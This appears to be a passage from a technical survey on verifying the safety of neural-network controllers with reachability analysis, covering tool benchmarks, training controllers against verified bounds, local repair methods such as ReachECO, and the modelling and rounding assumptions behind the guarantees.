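Wang and colleagues ran their 30 problems on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Of these problems, 24 combined systems of two to four variables with networks of between two layers of 20 units and three layers of 100. POLAR-Express took between 0.15 and 4.2 seconds on each of them. The larger problems separated the tools more clearly:

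| Tool | Resolved / attempted | Cruise control: 6 inputs, 3 layers of 20 | Attitude control: 6 inputs, 3 layers of 64 | Quadrotor: 12 inputs, 3 layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 30 / 30 | 2.8 s | 8.6 s | 529 s |
| CORA | 25 / 28 | 3.7 s | 1.9 s | unsound sets |
| JuliaReach | 18 / 28 | inconclusive | 19.9 s | inconclusive |
| Verisig 2.0 | 14 / 18 | 1,980 s | inconclusive | failed in the first step |
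| RINO | 12 / 17 | 10.1 s | 121 s | crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 / 30 | inconclusive | inconclusive | failed after 3 steps |
| NNV | 0 / 29 | inconclusive | inconclusive | failed after 1 step |

Verisig 2.0 and RINO attempted fewer problems mainly because they require smooth activation functions. Verisig 2.0 spent almost five hours on the first step of the quadrotor benchmark. CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs, so they were not valid enclosures. CORA's total of 25 also includes three results on a smaller benchmark where Wang and colleagues found a similar problem.

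Using 12 threads cut POLAR-Express's time on the quadrotor from 1,007 to 529 seconds. On one of the smallest problems, the overhead of managing threads raised the time from 0.17 to 0.62 seconds.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. In the July 2026 edition, four tools ran on the same server, on 12 benchmarks whose networks had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. In the table, a plain number is the time in seconds for a proof, ✗ means a disproof, ? means an inconclusive result, and – means no reported result.

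| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Cart with rotating weight, relu | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| Same, tanh output | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Same, sigmoid | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.65 | ✗ 0.03 | 4.1 |
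| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | ? | 67.3 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.39 |
| Airplane | 12 | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,466 | – | ? |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
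| Spacecraft docking | 4 | ? | – | – | ? |
| Cart-pole | 4 | ? | ? | – | – |

The twelfth benchmark, a vertical collision-avoidance system, runs in discrete time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach settled every case they reported in less than 0.4 seconds.

The immrax results are for a slightly different problem, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed times. This explains why immrax disproved the single-pendulum specification that the other tools proved. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a disproof in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.

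Disproofs were fast because a single run that violates a specification disproves it. The tools needed at most 7 seconds to disprove a specification of the double pendulum or the airplane. Proving the other double-pendulum specification took 67 seconds in CROWN-Reach and almost 14 minutes in JuliaReach.

No tool proved the docking or cart-pole specification for the full set of starting states. CORA proved the cart-pole specification for a set of starting states 40% as wide in each of the four variables, which is 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach proved the docking specification after halving the range of starting speeds. It proved the quadrotor specification for a set of starting states 1% as wide in each uncertain variable.

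Progress since the previous year was mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with the same four tools, plus NNV. The four tools solved essentially the same cases in 2026, but JuliaReach became two to three and a half times faster on several of them after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to tenfold in one year. A tenfold difference in speed between two tools may therefore reflect the quality of the code as much as the method.

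### Tuning and what the comparisons can show

In the competition, developers choose the settings for their own tools. CORA's team tuned its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's used a different tolerance and grid of pieces for many of them. The times therefore reflect experts working on problems they know in advance, and they exclude the hours spent tuning. An inconclusive result doesn't show that a method can't solve the problem, because the developers may not have found the right settings. Sasaki and colleagues say they don't aim to rank the tools.

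The 2023 comparison has a different bias, because Wang and colleagues tuned all the tools themselves and presumably knew their own best. They tried to make the computed sets similar before comparing times. JuliaReach was inconclusive on cruise control in their test, but in 2026 it proved the competition's version in half a second. The controller, the starting set and the tool's code may all have changed in between, so these results don't isolate the effect of tuning, but they are a good reason not to treat the 2023 failures as permanent.

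### What makes an analysis expensive

More uncertain variables increase the computation in two ways, by making each Taylor model larger and by increasing the number of pieces. POLAR-Express took about 60 times as long on the 12-variable quadrotor as on the six-variable attitude controller, although both networks had three hidden layers of 64 units. The horizon and the equations may explain part of the difference. Even a small network can take a long time to verify if it controls a difficult system.

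The width of the starting set matters even more. JuliaReach's successful quadrotor run took about 10 seconds, but its starting set was 100 times narrower than the full set in six variables. Covering the full set with pieces of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces because it could handle much larger ones.

The docking benchmark also shows the effect of a small safety margin. The spacecraft's speed limit increases with its distance from the target. At the nearest starting corner the limit is about 0.403, and the fastest allowed start has a speed of 0.396. This margin of about 0.007 leaves little room for overestimation, though Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. In 2023, POLAR-Express verified a similar docking task in 45 seconds, but with a range of starting positions 2 units wide instead of 36 and a single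 starting velocity.

A longer horizon adds steps, and each extra step can loosen the later sets. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so an analysis has to go through the control loop 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this problem because of its high control frequency.

Instability makes long horizons take much more computation. If the enclosure grows by 2% per step in every direction, it is 2.7 times as wide after 50 steps. To offset this growth, the verifier has to start with pieces 2.7 times narrower, which means about 380 times as many pieces for six variables. After 500 steps, the enclosure is about 20,000 times as wide in every direction.

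Graphics processors reduce the time per piece because they can bound many pieces at once. For the ten-joint robot arm, DiffReach took 0.053 seconds for the whole starting set and 0.385 seconds, about seven times as long, for 512 pieces. But halving the ranges of just nine of the ten uncertain joint speeds already produces 512 pieces, so faster hardware doesn't remove the exponential growth in the number of pieces. Sasaki and colleagues list no graphics processor in the competition server's specifications, so CROWN-Reach and immrax, which can both use one, might run faster on a machine that has one.

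### Many loose bounds or a few tight ones

One CROWN bound on the quadrotor network takes as much computation as 42 interval bounds. If only two variables were uncertain, 42 pieces would be enough to divide each variable into about six parts, which reduces a first-order error about sixfold. With six uncertain variables, 42 pieces allow fewer than two parts per variable and reduce the error by less than half. Tight bounds therefore become a more efficient use of computation as the number of uncertain variables grows.

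Tight bounds matter more with feedback, because a loose set makes all the later steps harder. In the 2023 comparison, α,β-CROWN with Flow* produced large sets that slowed the later steps. On cruise control, it ran for 1,806 seconds without a result, while POLAR-Express took 2.8 seconds.

In the competition, the tool that used fewer pieces was not always faster. For the ReLU controller of the cart with a rotating weight, CROWN-Reach needed 12 pieces and 2.9 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and 66 seconds. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach used 72, but CROWN-Reach was still 12 times faster. These times don't measure total work, because CROWN-Reach processes its pieces in parallel, while JuliaReach processed them one after another, at least for the cart.

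Shen and Chou compared splitting with tuning the bounds by gradient descent. The original enclosure had a volume of 91.9 and took 0.0021 seconds to compute. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume to 27.6 and took 0.0048 seconds. Twenty rounds of gradient descent reduced it to 18.2 but took 0.108 seconds, over 20 times as long as splitting.

A verifier can also run the faster method first and the slower one only where the faster one fails. If interval bounds settle 90% of the pieces and CROWN handles the rest, the average piece takes 1 + 0.1 × 42 = 5.2 times as much computation as one interval bound, compared with 42 times if CROWN is used everywhere.

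## Training and repairing controllers against the bound

Engineers usually verify a controller after designing it. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Design-while-Verify* that this order often leads to many iterations and still no guarantee, because a failed proof doesn't show what to change. The bound on the violation does show this, because it is a number that depends on the controller's parameters. A training procedure can therefore lower the bound gradually, and the proof is complete when it reaches zero.

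### What lowering the bound changes

Suppose the controller in the running example has an adjustable gain k, so that π(x) = k·relu(−x) − k·relu(x). The true next state is then (1 − ½k)x, and the rule is still x ≤ 0.6 after one step from [−1, 1]. The table compares the true worst violation with two bounds on it:

| Gain k | True worst violation | Affine bound, slope ½ | Plain interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
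| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Training that starts at k = 0.4 and lowers the affine bound will raise the gain. Raising it to k = 0.8 removes real violations. Beyond that the controller is already safe, and the 0.2 remaining in the bound is looseness, which disappears at k = 1.6. Training on simulated runs would not push the gain past 0.8, because no run breaks the rule there.

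The last column shows how training against a bound can go wrong. Plain intervals treat the controller's output as a worst-case disturbance, so their bound falls as the gain falls. Training to minimize that bound would drive the gain to zero. The bound would then be exact, at 0.4, but the controller would do nothing and the system would still break the rule.

This is an extreme case of the general objection that training against a bound may favour controllers that are easy to analyse over controllers that perform well. The objection also applies to the affine bound. Training against it doubles the gain from 0.8 to 1.6 only to complete the proof, and a stronger push may waste energy or wear out a motor. Several of the studies below report rewards, which help to show how much performance is lost in practice.

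### VEL: small programs and random perturbations

VEL, the tool by Wang and Zhu, trains controllers written as short programs. The oscillator's program, for example, has at most nine adjustable numbers and applies one of two linear rules, depending on whether a linear expression in the two state variables is positive. VEL first trains the program with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward that favours the goal and penalizes unsafe states.

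A hard switch between two rules would make the action jump. VEL therefore blends them. If c is the tested expression and u₁ and u₂ are the two rules, the action is

σ(c)·u₁ + (1 − σ(c))·u₂,

where σ is the sigmoid function. Taylor models can pass through this formula, so Flow* can enclose the whole closed loop. The proof covers the blended controller, which is therefore the one to install.

Flow* returns the bound but not its derivatives, so VEL estimates them. Each round goes as follows:

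1. Compute the flowpipe for the current parameters θ, and stop if the bound on the violation is zero.
2. Draw a random direction ω from a normal distribution, and compute the bound L at θ + νω and at θ − νω, where ν is a small number.
3. Use the difference between the two bounds to estimate the gradient, and move θ a little way downhill.

A standard form of this estimate is

[L(θ + νω) − L(θ − νω)] / (2ν) · ω.

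In the running example with k = 1, ν = 0.1 and ω = 1, the affine bound is 0.125 at k = 1.1 and 0.175 at k = 0.9. The estimated slope is (0.125 − 0.175)/0.2 = −0.25, which equals the exact slope. With a learning rate of 0.4, the next gain is 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.1.

The estimate becomes noisier as the number of parameters grows. It is correct on average, but a single random direction among n parameters captures only about 1/n of the gradient's squared length. This is tolerable for nine parameters but very inefficient for the thousands of weights in a network.

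Wang and Zhu tested VEL on common control benchmarks, including cruise control, a pendulum, a cart-pole, a unicycle and a quadrotor. Half of the initial programs passed verification immediately. The other half had performed well in tests but failed verification, so they needed the loop. In these experiments, VEL ended with a proof on every benchmark, and the bound averaged over five random seeds fell to zero. The loop is not guaranteed to succeed, since it can settle at a bound above zero.

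Three of the proofs cover unlimited time. The pendulum starts with its angle and angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1. VEL proves that it eventually returns to that region and stays safe on the way, so the same argument applies again from there.

Wang and Zhu also trained neural controllers for the same benchmarks and verified them with two existing tools, Verisig and ReachNN*. On the oscillator, each tool needed more than 100 seconds for a simple two-layer network. At that speed, a training loop that computed two bounds in each of 100 rounds would spend over five hours on verification alone. On a cart with a rotating weight, ReachNN* ran for more than 13,000 seconds and produced sets too loose to use. Verifying the programs took much less time on every benchmark except mountain car. That benchmark switches between different equations of motion, and VEL isn't optimized for such systems.

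Wang and Zhu say they don't intend this as a comparison of the tools, and it would be a poor one because the tools verified different controllers. They argue that a loop has to call its verifier many times, so a controller that takes minutes to verify is unsuitable for it. Faster tools such as POLAR-Express have since weakened this argument for small systems.

### Gradients through the verifier

Interval and affine bounds consist of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so a program can differentiate them. One backward pass gives the derivative of the bound with respect to every weight in the network, and takes a small multiple of the work needed to compute the bound. "Failing with Grace" and DiffReach both use these derivatives, and Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik based a full reinforcement-learning method, VSRL, on them in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic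 Models*.

In VSRL, both the controller and the dynamics are neural networks, and α,β-CROWN bounds the two together. The training loss combines the ordinary reward, a penalty for unsafe states in simulated runs, and the bound on the states reachable within K steps. VSRL starts with a small K and increases it in stages, because training on a long horizon from the start would fail, as the first bounds would be far too loose to give useful gradients.

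With a longer horizon, training a controller to be safe at step 30 may make it unsafe at step 10, and the proof requires safety at both. VSRL therefore keeps a list of the starting states that led to a safety violation, or nearly did, at any earlier stage, and continues to train on them.

Memory is another obstacle, because a bound over K steps requires K copies of both networks. VSRL divides the horizon into segments and puts a new box around the states at the end of each. It computes gradients only through the last segment, so memory use depends on the length of that segment and not on K. The segments are several steps long, partly to limit wrapping and partly because a controller trained one step at a time can end up beside an obstacle and moving towards it, safe at step k but with no way to stay safe at step k + 1.

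If some starting states still lack a proof, VSRL trains more controllers. It groups the remaining regions by the rule the system might break when starting there, such as avoiding a particular obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It stores every verified region with its controller. When the system starts, it looks up the region that contains its initial state and uses that region's controller for the whole run.

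Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with six reinforcement-learning methods that penalize unsafe behaviour but don't use a verifier in training. The table gives the number of steps for which α,β-CROWN could prove safety from every starting state:

| Task | State variables | VSRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
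| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Lane following needed one controller, vehicle avoidance needed two, and the planar quadrotor needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. Wu and colleagues also simulated full 500-step episodes from ten million sampled starting states per task. VSRL had no violations, while every other method had some in every task.

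Requiring a proof for every starting region makes some gaps look larger than they are. In lane following, one of the other methods had an 80-step proof for 99.8% of the starting regions but only a 7-step proof for all of them, so VSRL's tenfold advantage comes from the last 0.2%. The difference is much more substantial for the planar quadrotor, where several of the other controllers had no 50-step proof for any starting region, although more than 99% of their simulated runs were safe for that long. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't produce verifiable controllers, but it doesn't compare VSRL with another method that trains against a verifier.

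### Training for a fast verifier

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, leave out the reward altogether. Their loss depends only on the boxes that CROWN computes, one step at a time. It has terms for

- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal,
- the overlap of each box with the goal and with the obstacles,
- the volume of each box, and
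- the change from one box to the next late in the run.

The aim is a controller that even a fast verifier with loose bounds can prove safe, so that a vehicle could check its own safety while moving, when goals and obstacles may change.

In their main test, a unicycle has to reach a goal in 24 steps and avoid two obstacles. They trained three controllers. The first was trained with the numerical gradients of *Verification in the Loop*, by Wang and colleagues, and its path depended heavily on the exact starting state. The second was a linear rule trained with CROWN's gradients. Its sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but its boxes touched one, so the proof failed. The third was a network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units, also trained with CROWN's gradients, and its boxes avoided both obstacles.

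The network was easier to verify here than the simpler linear rule. It could steer so that the boxes stayed small and clear of the obstacles, while the linear rule had too few parameters to adjust. Differentiation also cut training time on the oscillator to 44.52 seconds, from 187.60 seconds with numerical gradients.

The volume term gives the clearest evidence on whether a controller must perform worse to be verifiable. Chaudhury and colleagues trained the unicycle's controller with a weight of 0.05 on this term and again with a weight of 4. The sampled runs were almost the same, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight, so in this case training removed looseness from the bound without visibly changing the vehicle's behavior.

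The last term encourages a box that the system can't leave. In one run the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which extends the guarantee to all later times. That box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of 1 unit. The proof therefore shows that the unicycle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside the goal.

Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller for a simplified quadrotor model with six state variables, and its boxes avoided two obstacles for 20 steps. Every term in the loss is a penalty that training can trade against the others, so a low loss does not prove that the finished controller is safe, and the verifier still has to check it.

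### Controllers that are constant on each cell

All of these methods have to enclose the network's output. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by changing the network's input. Its method divides the state space into a grid of cells and adds a layer that replaces each state with the limits of its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. All states in a cell therefore give the network the same input and produce the same action.

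The verifier BBReach cuts the current box along the cell boundaries and runs the network once for each piece. This gives the exact action, whatever the network's size or activation function. A Taylor model then encloses the motion under that constant action. BBReach merges neighbouring boxes after each step, because otherwise the number of pieces could grow exponentially.

The running example can use cells 0.25 wide, each with the action that π takes at its centre. In the cell from 0.75 to 1, the action is −0.875, so the next state is x − 0.4375. This is at most 0.5625, which proves the rule. Plain interval arithmetic on the original controller, with pieces of the same width, gave an upper bound of 0.625.

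With cells 0.5 wide, the action in the last cell is −0.75, and a state near 1 moves to about 0.625, which is a real violation of the rule by 0.025. Using a constant action in each cell removes the looseness of the network bounds but makes the controller less precise, so the cells have to be small enough for the task.

Tian and colleagues trained 28 networks on seven tasks with two to six state variables. The grid had little effect on the reward and added at most 7.6 seconds to the training time on any task. In one task, BBReach proved that the system reaches its goal safely, while Verisig 2.0 and POLAR stopped early because their sets had grown too large. The tools again verified different controllers, since BBReach works only on networks with the extra layer. Simulations suggest that the ordinary controller was also safe, so Verisig 2.0 and POLAR probably failed because their bounds were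 too loose.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

When a box touches the unsafe set, the harmful action may have come many steps earlier, as when a car brakes too late. Retraining on the failed box is then pointless. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) works with decision trees, which also give one action to each box-shaped region. Its verifier records the actions that led to each failed box and follows them backwards to an earlier region. The tree then continues its ordinary reinforcement learning, but half of its practice runs start in these earlier regions.

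To measure the verifier's contribution, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all practice runs starting from the usual states. On a mountain-car task, where a weak car has to swing out of a valley within 200 steps, none of the 12 original trees had a complete proof. VESPA produced a fully proved tree in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the loop without traced regions. Starting some practice runs from the traced regions helped, but most of these trees would have become provable with more practice alone.

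On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with VESPA and to at least 85.2 without the traced regions. No run reached the target of 200 steps. In 40 of 48 VESPA runs, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching it.

The cart-pole trees also show why a high reward is weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues selected six trees with nearly the maximum reward, and none was proved safe for 200 steps. One tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure in that tree.

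### ReachECO: patching single cells

Retraining changes the controller everywhere, so repairing one failure can create another. ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, changes the action only in the cells that need a different one. They apply it to Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which learn by gradient descent but run as logic circuits built from small lookup tables. These circuits round their inputs, so their output is also constant on each cell.

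In a simplified example of the search, a car is 5 metres from an obstacle and moves 3 metres per step. Braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per step before it moves, and a distance of zero counts as a crash. The controller coasts, so after one step the car is 2 metres away, still at speed 3. Coasting or braking from here would cause a crash, so the search goes back one step. Braking from the first state leaves the car 3 metres away at speed 2, then 2 metres away at speed 1, and then it can stop, so the patch belongs in the cell that contains the first state.

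ReachECO does this with boxes:

1. It runs the reachability analysis forward until a box touches the unsafe set, or a region from which it has already proved a violation unavoidable.
2. It looks for another action in that box's cell that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for two safe steps, then three, and so on.
3. It stores all the safe options it finds. A cell can have only one action, and repairs for different failures may demand different ones, so a constraint solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.
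4. It patches the cells and repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the patch could affect.

In the circuit, the patch detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the output. Everywhere else, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original.

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO. First, any controller it returns is safe over the stated horizon, or for all time if the boxes stop growing. Second, it always terminates, because there are finitely many cells and actions and each new constraint rules out the controller that caused the failure. Third, it finds a safe controller if some assignment of the searched actions to the cells would pass the same box analysis. The last two results assume that the constraint solver always finds a solution when one exists. An "unknown" answer doesn't prove that no safe controller exists, since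 smaller cells, tighter boxes or other actions might provide one.

They tested ReachECO on three tasks.

**Cruise control.** All five controllers were proved safe for unlimited time from starting states that cover about 96% of the region where a crash is avoidable. When ReachECO was given only the information that a collision is unsafe and tried only full braking, the repair took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells. When it was also given the exact set of states that lead to an unavoidable crash, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the cells. Retraining the same type of controller with this information took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the cells. Another method, which retrained networks without this information, never reached 100% safety even in simulation.

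No tool proved safety for the full set of starting states in the competition's spacecraft docking benchmark in 2025 or 2026. ReachECO proved safety until docking for three other controllers, from a larger starting set than the competition's and over more than 850 steps. The repairs took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309, fewer than one in 100,000. Before its repair, only 75.9% of the third controller's simulated runs were safe. These results suggest that the choice of controller accounts for much of the benchmark's difficulty, but they don't solve the competition problem, which concerns a particular tanh network.

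The original controller for steering a car past two obstacles was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the boxes bounding its possible states touched the unsafe set at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the safety proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never enter several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the changes there removed rare crashes that sampling missed or only made the boxes less loose.

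The search becomes slow when a repair has to go back many steps. It took 163 seconds on average for cruise control with a smaller starting set and 11 possible actions. Storing the regions already proved hopeless reduced this to 29 seconds. All three tasks have few state variables.

### The effect on reward

These studies let us test the objection that verifiable controllers perform worse. For VSRL, the table compares the verified controller's reward with the highest reward among the six other methods. For VESPA and ReachECO, it compares each controller before and after the change.

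| Method and task | Reward without verification | Reward with verification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL, lane following | 383 | 214 | −44% |
| VSRL, avoiding vehicles | 393 | 401 | +2% |
| VSRL, planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 411 | 401 | −2% |
| VSRL, planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 374 | 364 | −3% |
| VSRL, quadrotor in three dimensions | 145 | 122 | −16% |
| VESPA, cart-pole | 496 | 423 | −15% |
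| VESPA, mountain car | 84 | 92 | +10% |
| ReachECO, cruise control | 2,434 | 3,861 | +59% |
| ReachECO, docking, third controller | 3.003 | 3.060 | +2% |

The objection holds for only some tasks. Reward rose where the original controller often failed, which makes sense because a crash or a missed goal also lowers reward. Reward fell most in lane following, where the other controllers were already safe in more than 99.9% of simulated runs. Safer driving could gain almost nothing there, and proving the last few starting states safe came with a large drop in reward.

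Some of the changes have other causes. The three VSRL differences of 2% or 3% are within the variation between episodes. On cart-pole, the reward also fell to 477 when VESPA's loop ran without the traced regions, so about a quarter of the loss came from further training alone. König and colleagues suggest that the practice runs were too short, because they ended at step 200 while the reward counts 500 steps.

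None of these comparisons separates the reward lost to safety from the reward lost to making the controller easy to verify. A controller may slow down near an obstacle because speed is dangerous there or because speed makes the boxes grow. The unicycle experiment with two volume weights comes closest to separating the two losses, and there the tighter boxes barely reduced the reward. It would be useful to train one controller against a loose bound and another against a tight one, then compare their rewards at the same level of true safety.

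### Verify the network or replace it?

An engineer whose network fails verification can either train it against the bound or replace it with a program, a tree or a cell-wise controller. Replacement predates most of these tools. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) took a network trained by reinforcement learning and searched for a simpler program that represents a safe version of its behaviour.

Simple controllers take less time to analyse, which matters most inside a training loop. They can also be repaired locally. If a controller divides the state space into cells, one cell can be changed without affecting the others, whereas changing a weight in a network affects its output over large parts of the state space. ReachECO can guarantee that it terminates because it can change cells independently. An engineer can also read a program with two linear rules.

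The evidence that simple controllers perform as well comes mostly from small systems. Tian and colleagues found similar rewards with up to six state variables, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The network doesn't have to store the cells, but a wide box can cross many of them. A controller that works from camera images has thousands of inputs, which makes cutting boxes along a grid infeasible. Differentiable bounds don't need a grid, and VSRL used them with twelve state variables, though only for 15 steps.

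Replacement also means that the proof covers only the new controller, not the original network, so any tests of performance or comfort have to start again. This may rule out replacement for an engineer who has to certify a network already in service.

A shield normally lets the network choose the action, but switches to a simple, verified backup controller when the system is about to leave the region where the backup can guarantee safety. Wang and Zhu note that the backup usually performs worse than the network, so the less often it intervenes, the better. The shield has to remain in place as long as the system runs, and König and colleagues point out that it needs its own safety proof.

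For a system with few state variables, a cell-wise controller with local repairs currently seems better. ReachECO produced proofs over hundreds of steps, and rewards didn't fall in the tasks where Kresse and colleagues compared them. With more variables or richer inputs, training the network against a differentiable bound is more practical, but the proofs cover far fewer steps.

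## What the guarantee assumes: the model, the arithmetic, the sensors and the horizon

A safety proof holds for the system the verifier analysed. That system follows a given equation or trained model, usually calculates in exact real numbers, reads its state without error and runs for a fixed number of steps. Real systems differ on all four points, and any of these differences can make a controller unsafe despite a valid proof. The usual remedy is to bound the difference and add it to the analysis as further uncertainty.

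### Errors in the model

Suppose the actuator in the running example is weaker than the model assumes, so that the real system follows x⁺ = x + 0.35π(x). The model's next state is at most 0.5, which proves that the model satisfies the rule x ≤ 0.6. The real next state is 0.65x, so starting at x = 1 leads to 0.65, which breaks the rule even though the proof is correct for the model.

If the real next state always lies within ε of the predicted one, the verifier can add the interval [−ε, ε] to its enclosure at every step. Here the real and predicted states differ by 0.15|x|, so ε = 0.15. The bound becomes 0.65, and the proof correctly fails. The proof would still hold for any ε up to 0.1.

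VELM, the method that Wang and Zhu developed for safe learning in an unknown environment, takes both the model and ε from data:

1. Run the real system and record each state, action and next state.
2. Search for a formula f that predicts the next state. The search, called symbolic regression, combines variables and constants using arithmetic, sines and cosines. For cart-pole, it found that the new position is the old one plus 0.02 times the speed.
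3. Choose ε so that every recorded next state lies within ε of its prediction. The model is then f(s, a) + [−ε, ε].
4. Train a neural controller on this model, put a shield around it, and use the shielded controller to collect more data.

Wang and Zhu use a formula because enclosures computed through a neural model become too loose over a long run. VELM keeps its formula until a new transition falls outside the band, then fits another.

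To build the shield, VELM trains a second controller that imitates the network with a separate linear rule for each time step. Training continues until the bound on this controller's violation is zero, as in VEL. Flow* then computes a verified safe set for each step. When the network proposes an action, the shield computes the range of next states that the model allows. If the whole range lies in one of the verified sets for any step up to the next one, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it applies the linear rule for a set that contains the current state, which takes the system into the following set. The state therefore stays in the verified sets as long as the model's band contains the real next state.

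Wang and Zhu prove that if the band misses the real next state with probability less than δ for every state and action, the system is safe for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.001 and t = 200, this bound is about 0.82, so the chance of failure could be as high as 18% even though the model is right 99.9% of the time at each step. Guaranteeing 99% safety over the same 200 steps would require a δ of about 0.00005. These figures are pessimistic because every miss counts as a failure, while a small miss far from the unsafe set usually does no harm.

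Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks against SPICE, which learns a neural model, approximates it linearly and checks only the next few steps. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps. On cart-pole, VELM's shield overrode 12% of the network's actions, compared with 81% for SPICE. In most tasks, VELM's reward was similar to that of a learning algorithm with no safety constraint. VELM's first controller explores at random without a shield, but its later controllers had almost no violations. The comparison doesn't show how reliable the error band is by itself, since SPICE also loses accuracy through its linear approximation and short look-ahead.

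The weak point of the guarantee is that ε is only the largest error seen so far. Suppose the true function is x² on [0, 1], and the model is the network 0.5x + relu(x − 0.5). The two agree at 0, 0.5 and 1, so data from those three points would give ε = 0, even though the error at x = 0.25 is 0.0625.

If a model is fixed in advance and its test transitions are independent draws from one distribution, 4,603 of them are enough for 99% confidence that the error on a new draw will exceed the largest observed error at most 0.1% of the time. VELM's data don't meet these conditions, because the same transitions determine both f and ε, successive states in a run depend on each other, and each new controller can visit states that earlier ones never reached. The theorem also requires δ to hold for every state and action, while a test measures an average.

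A computer can prove the error bound if the true equation is known. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) replace a known equation ẋ = f(x) with a ReLU network N that is easier to analyse. After they train N on samples, a solver symbolically searches the whole region for a state where f and N differ by more than ε. In the example with x² and ε = 0.05, the solver could return x = 0.25. The method would then add that state and some neighbours to the training samples, and train and check N again.

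If the solver proves that no such state exists, every trajectory of the original system that stays in the region is also a trajectory of

ẋ = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

because d can always make up the difference. A safety proof for the second system then covers the first. Abate and colleagues obtained results comparable to those of Flow* on standard benchmarks, and also handled equations whose slope has no finite limit, which Flow* could not. But their certificate compares a network with an equation, and only measurements can show how well the equation describes a real machine. VELM starts without an equation, so it has nothing to certify its formula against.

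Even when the equations are known, the model that a tool analyses can differ from them. In the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, CORA's simulated runs and reachable sets on one benchmark differed from those of the other tools. This suggests that CORA was analysing a slightly different system.

### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of almost every calculation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, rounding usually changes the result of one operation by less than one part in ten million, but subtraction can magnify the error. For example, 1,000,000 + 0.01 − 1,000,000 comes out as 0, because the nearest numbers to 1,000,000 in this format are 0.0625 away.

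Rounding affects both the verifier and the controller. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* (2007) notes that standard floating-point arithmetic provides both operations. With three decimal digits, outward rounding puts 1/3 in [0.333, 0.334]. Rounding both ends to the nearest number would give [0.333, 0.333], which doesn't contain 1/3.

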